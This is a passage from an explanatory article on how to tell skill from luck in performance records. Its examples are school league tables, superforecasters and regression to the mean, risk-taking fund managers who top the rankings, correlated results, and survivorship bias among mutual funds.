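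George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein studied this problem with English exam results. They found that only a handful of schools were distinguishable from average, according to Public Finance, and called for an end to school league tables. In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) instead recommended printing prominent "health warnings" beside the tables. England's tables have included confidence intervals for Progress 8, a measure of how much pupils improve during secondary school. But the government couldn't calculate Progress 8 for 2025 or 2026 because the primary-school tests used as its starting point were canceled during the pandemic.

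### The top 2 percent of forecasters

American intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, named its most accurate forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. The first group was the top 2 percent. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, when regression toward the mean should have made them worse.

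The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. In the second year, giving even odds to every possibility would have scored 0.53, and the best superforecaster scored 0.14. AI Impacts reports that, despite some regression, roughly 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

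That is a remarkably high share for so small a group. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of the top 2 percent who finish there again depends on the correlation between years:

| Correlation between the two years | Share of the top 2 percent who repeat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 70% |

Baseball teams' overall records have a correlation of about 0.6 between seasons. If superforecasters had to finish in the top 2 percent again to keep their status, a 70 percent retention rate would require a correlation of 0.95 between forecasters' scores from one year to the next. That correlation seems too high to come from individual skill alone, because forecasters answer different questions each year. Something probably improved the superforecasters' scores after they were selected.

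The project had changed superforecasters' working conditions by teaming them with other excellent forecasters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that they were more likely than others to share news and question their teammates. Having to explain their reasoning also helped teams avoid errors. Mellers and colleagues attribute superforecasters' success to ability, task-specific skills, motivation and a better environment, and conclude that they are "partly discovered and partly created".

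The regression formula needs an extra term, T, for the effect of this treatment:

expected score = μ + R × (X − μ) + T

Here X is the forecaster's accuracy in the first year, on a scale where higher is better, and μ is the average. The top 2 percent average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If they're equally far above it the next year, R could be 0.6 and T about 1 standard deviation, or R could be 0.95 and T only about 0.1. In the first case, the project mostly created the part of its superforecasters' lead that regression would have removed, while in the second it mostly discovered people who were already that good.

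Randomly assigning half of the top forecasters to keep working alone would separate the two effects. It would be easier to compare people just above the 2 percent cut-off with people just below it. Their skills should be nearly equal, so a large gap the next year would come mostly from the teams and the title. But members of an elite team can learn from each other's forecasts, so their individual scores no longer measure only their own ability.

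An agency that just wants accurate forecasts can use the elite teams without knowing why they are accurate. Atanasov (2023) describes evidence that the forecasters' skill may matter more than how their forecasts are collected or combined. But a company that hires one superforecaster away from the team needs to know why, because it gets R without much of T.

The name "superforecaster" also suggests a clearer division than the data show. *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that there is no evidence of a natural gap between superforecasters and everyone else: "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent." This is right, but it doesn't count against their skill, because a top group can keep its advantage from year to year without a gap separating it from the rest, as the tallest 2 percent of people do.

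Professional football gives the teams with the worst records the first choice of new players, which tends to speed up the leaders' decline. The forecasting project instead gave extra help to its winners.

### When the best result is a worse sign than the next best

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) showed in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* that when luck affects some performers' results more than others', the very best performers may be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. In the cases discussed so far, a better result always meant a higher estimate of skill, even after shrinkage.

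Imagine 1,000 fund managers whose true skill has a standard deviation of 2 points a year. For the 900 who are careful, the effect of luck on results also has a standard deviation of 2 points. For the other 100, who take big risks, it is 10 points. The risk-takers are equally skilled on average, but the reliability of their results is only 4/(4 + 100), or about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for the careful managers.

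An observer who sees only a manager's result can't be sure which of the two groups the manager belongs to. The estimate of skill is therefore the average of the two groups' shrunken estimates, weighted by the chance that the manager belongs to each.

| Result above average | Chance the manager is a risk-taker | Estimated skill above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | 1.0 |
| 4 points | 7% | 1.9 |
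| 6 points | 20% | 2.5 |
| 8 points | 55% | 2.0 |
| 10 points | 91% | 0.8 |
| 12 points | 99% | 0.5 |

A manager who beats the average by 6 points is probably careful and good. A careful manager almost never beats it by 12, so one who does is almost certainly a risk-taker, and the result is weak evidence of skill. An investor choosing from the top of this table would do better with a manager who beat the average by 6 points than with one who beat it by 12.

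Knowing how much risk each manager took solves the problem. Six points is three standard deviations of luck for a careful manager, while 12 points is only 1.2 for a risk-taker. This is the reason to rank funds by t-statistics, as Fama and French did. The method works less well if a manager's risks rarely show up in the returns, as when a fund earns a small, steady profit by insuring others against a crash that hasn't happened yet.

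Besides risk-taking, this effect can come from early success leading to more success, as when a song sells because it is already popular. The biggest hits may then owe more to a lucky start than the moderately successful songs do.

Teams have little scope to mislead anyone with such gambles in close games, because each game counts as one win or one loss however much risk a team takes. Over 11 roughly even games, the standard deviation due to luck in the share of games won is about 0.15 for every team. If the games are independent and equally difficult, an 11-0 record is always better evidence of skill than 10-1.

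### How far to trust a record

The number of results counts only if they are reasonably independent. A forecaster who correctly expects a ceasefire might get ten related questions right for one reason. If the luck in any two of n results has a correlation of ρ, the record is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.1, 100 questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions is worth more than ten. The same applies to pupils taught by one teacher, or to a fund's monthly returns if they all depend on one bet about interest rates.

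The spread of skill determines how many results are enough. K is measured in whatever unit the record uses, but luck's share of the variance is comparable across fields:

| Performer | Length of record | K | Luck's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL team, all games | 17 games | 11 | 39% |
| Fertility clinic in the example | 200 treatments | 178 | 47% |
| Mutual fund, before fees | 112 months | 829 | 88% |
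| NFL team, close-game skill | 8 games | 100 or more | 93% or more |

A fund's nine-year record and a football team's close games in one season are therefore about equally hard to interpret. A longer record doesn't help much in either case. Even over 40-year careers, luck would account for 63 percent of the variance in fund managers' records.

Judging skill from a long record also assumes that the performer stayed the same. A hospital replaces surgeons, a school gets a new head, and a fund may change managers while keeping its name and advertised record. Older years should then count for less, which leaves fewer useful results. For a fund, it helps to check who made the decisions each year before counting that year's results.

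Finally, the record may leave out performers who quit or failed. Even without their results, it's possible to put limits on the success rate. Of the 485 funds, 308 disappeared over 20 years. The success rate is 6.4 percent if all of those would have trailed the passive funds, and 17.5 percent if they would have done as well as the survivors. Since bad funds close more often, the true figure is probably nearer the lower end.
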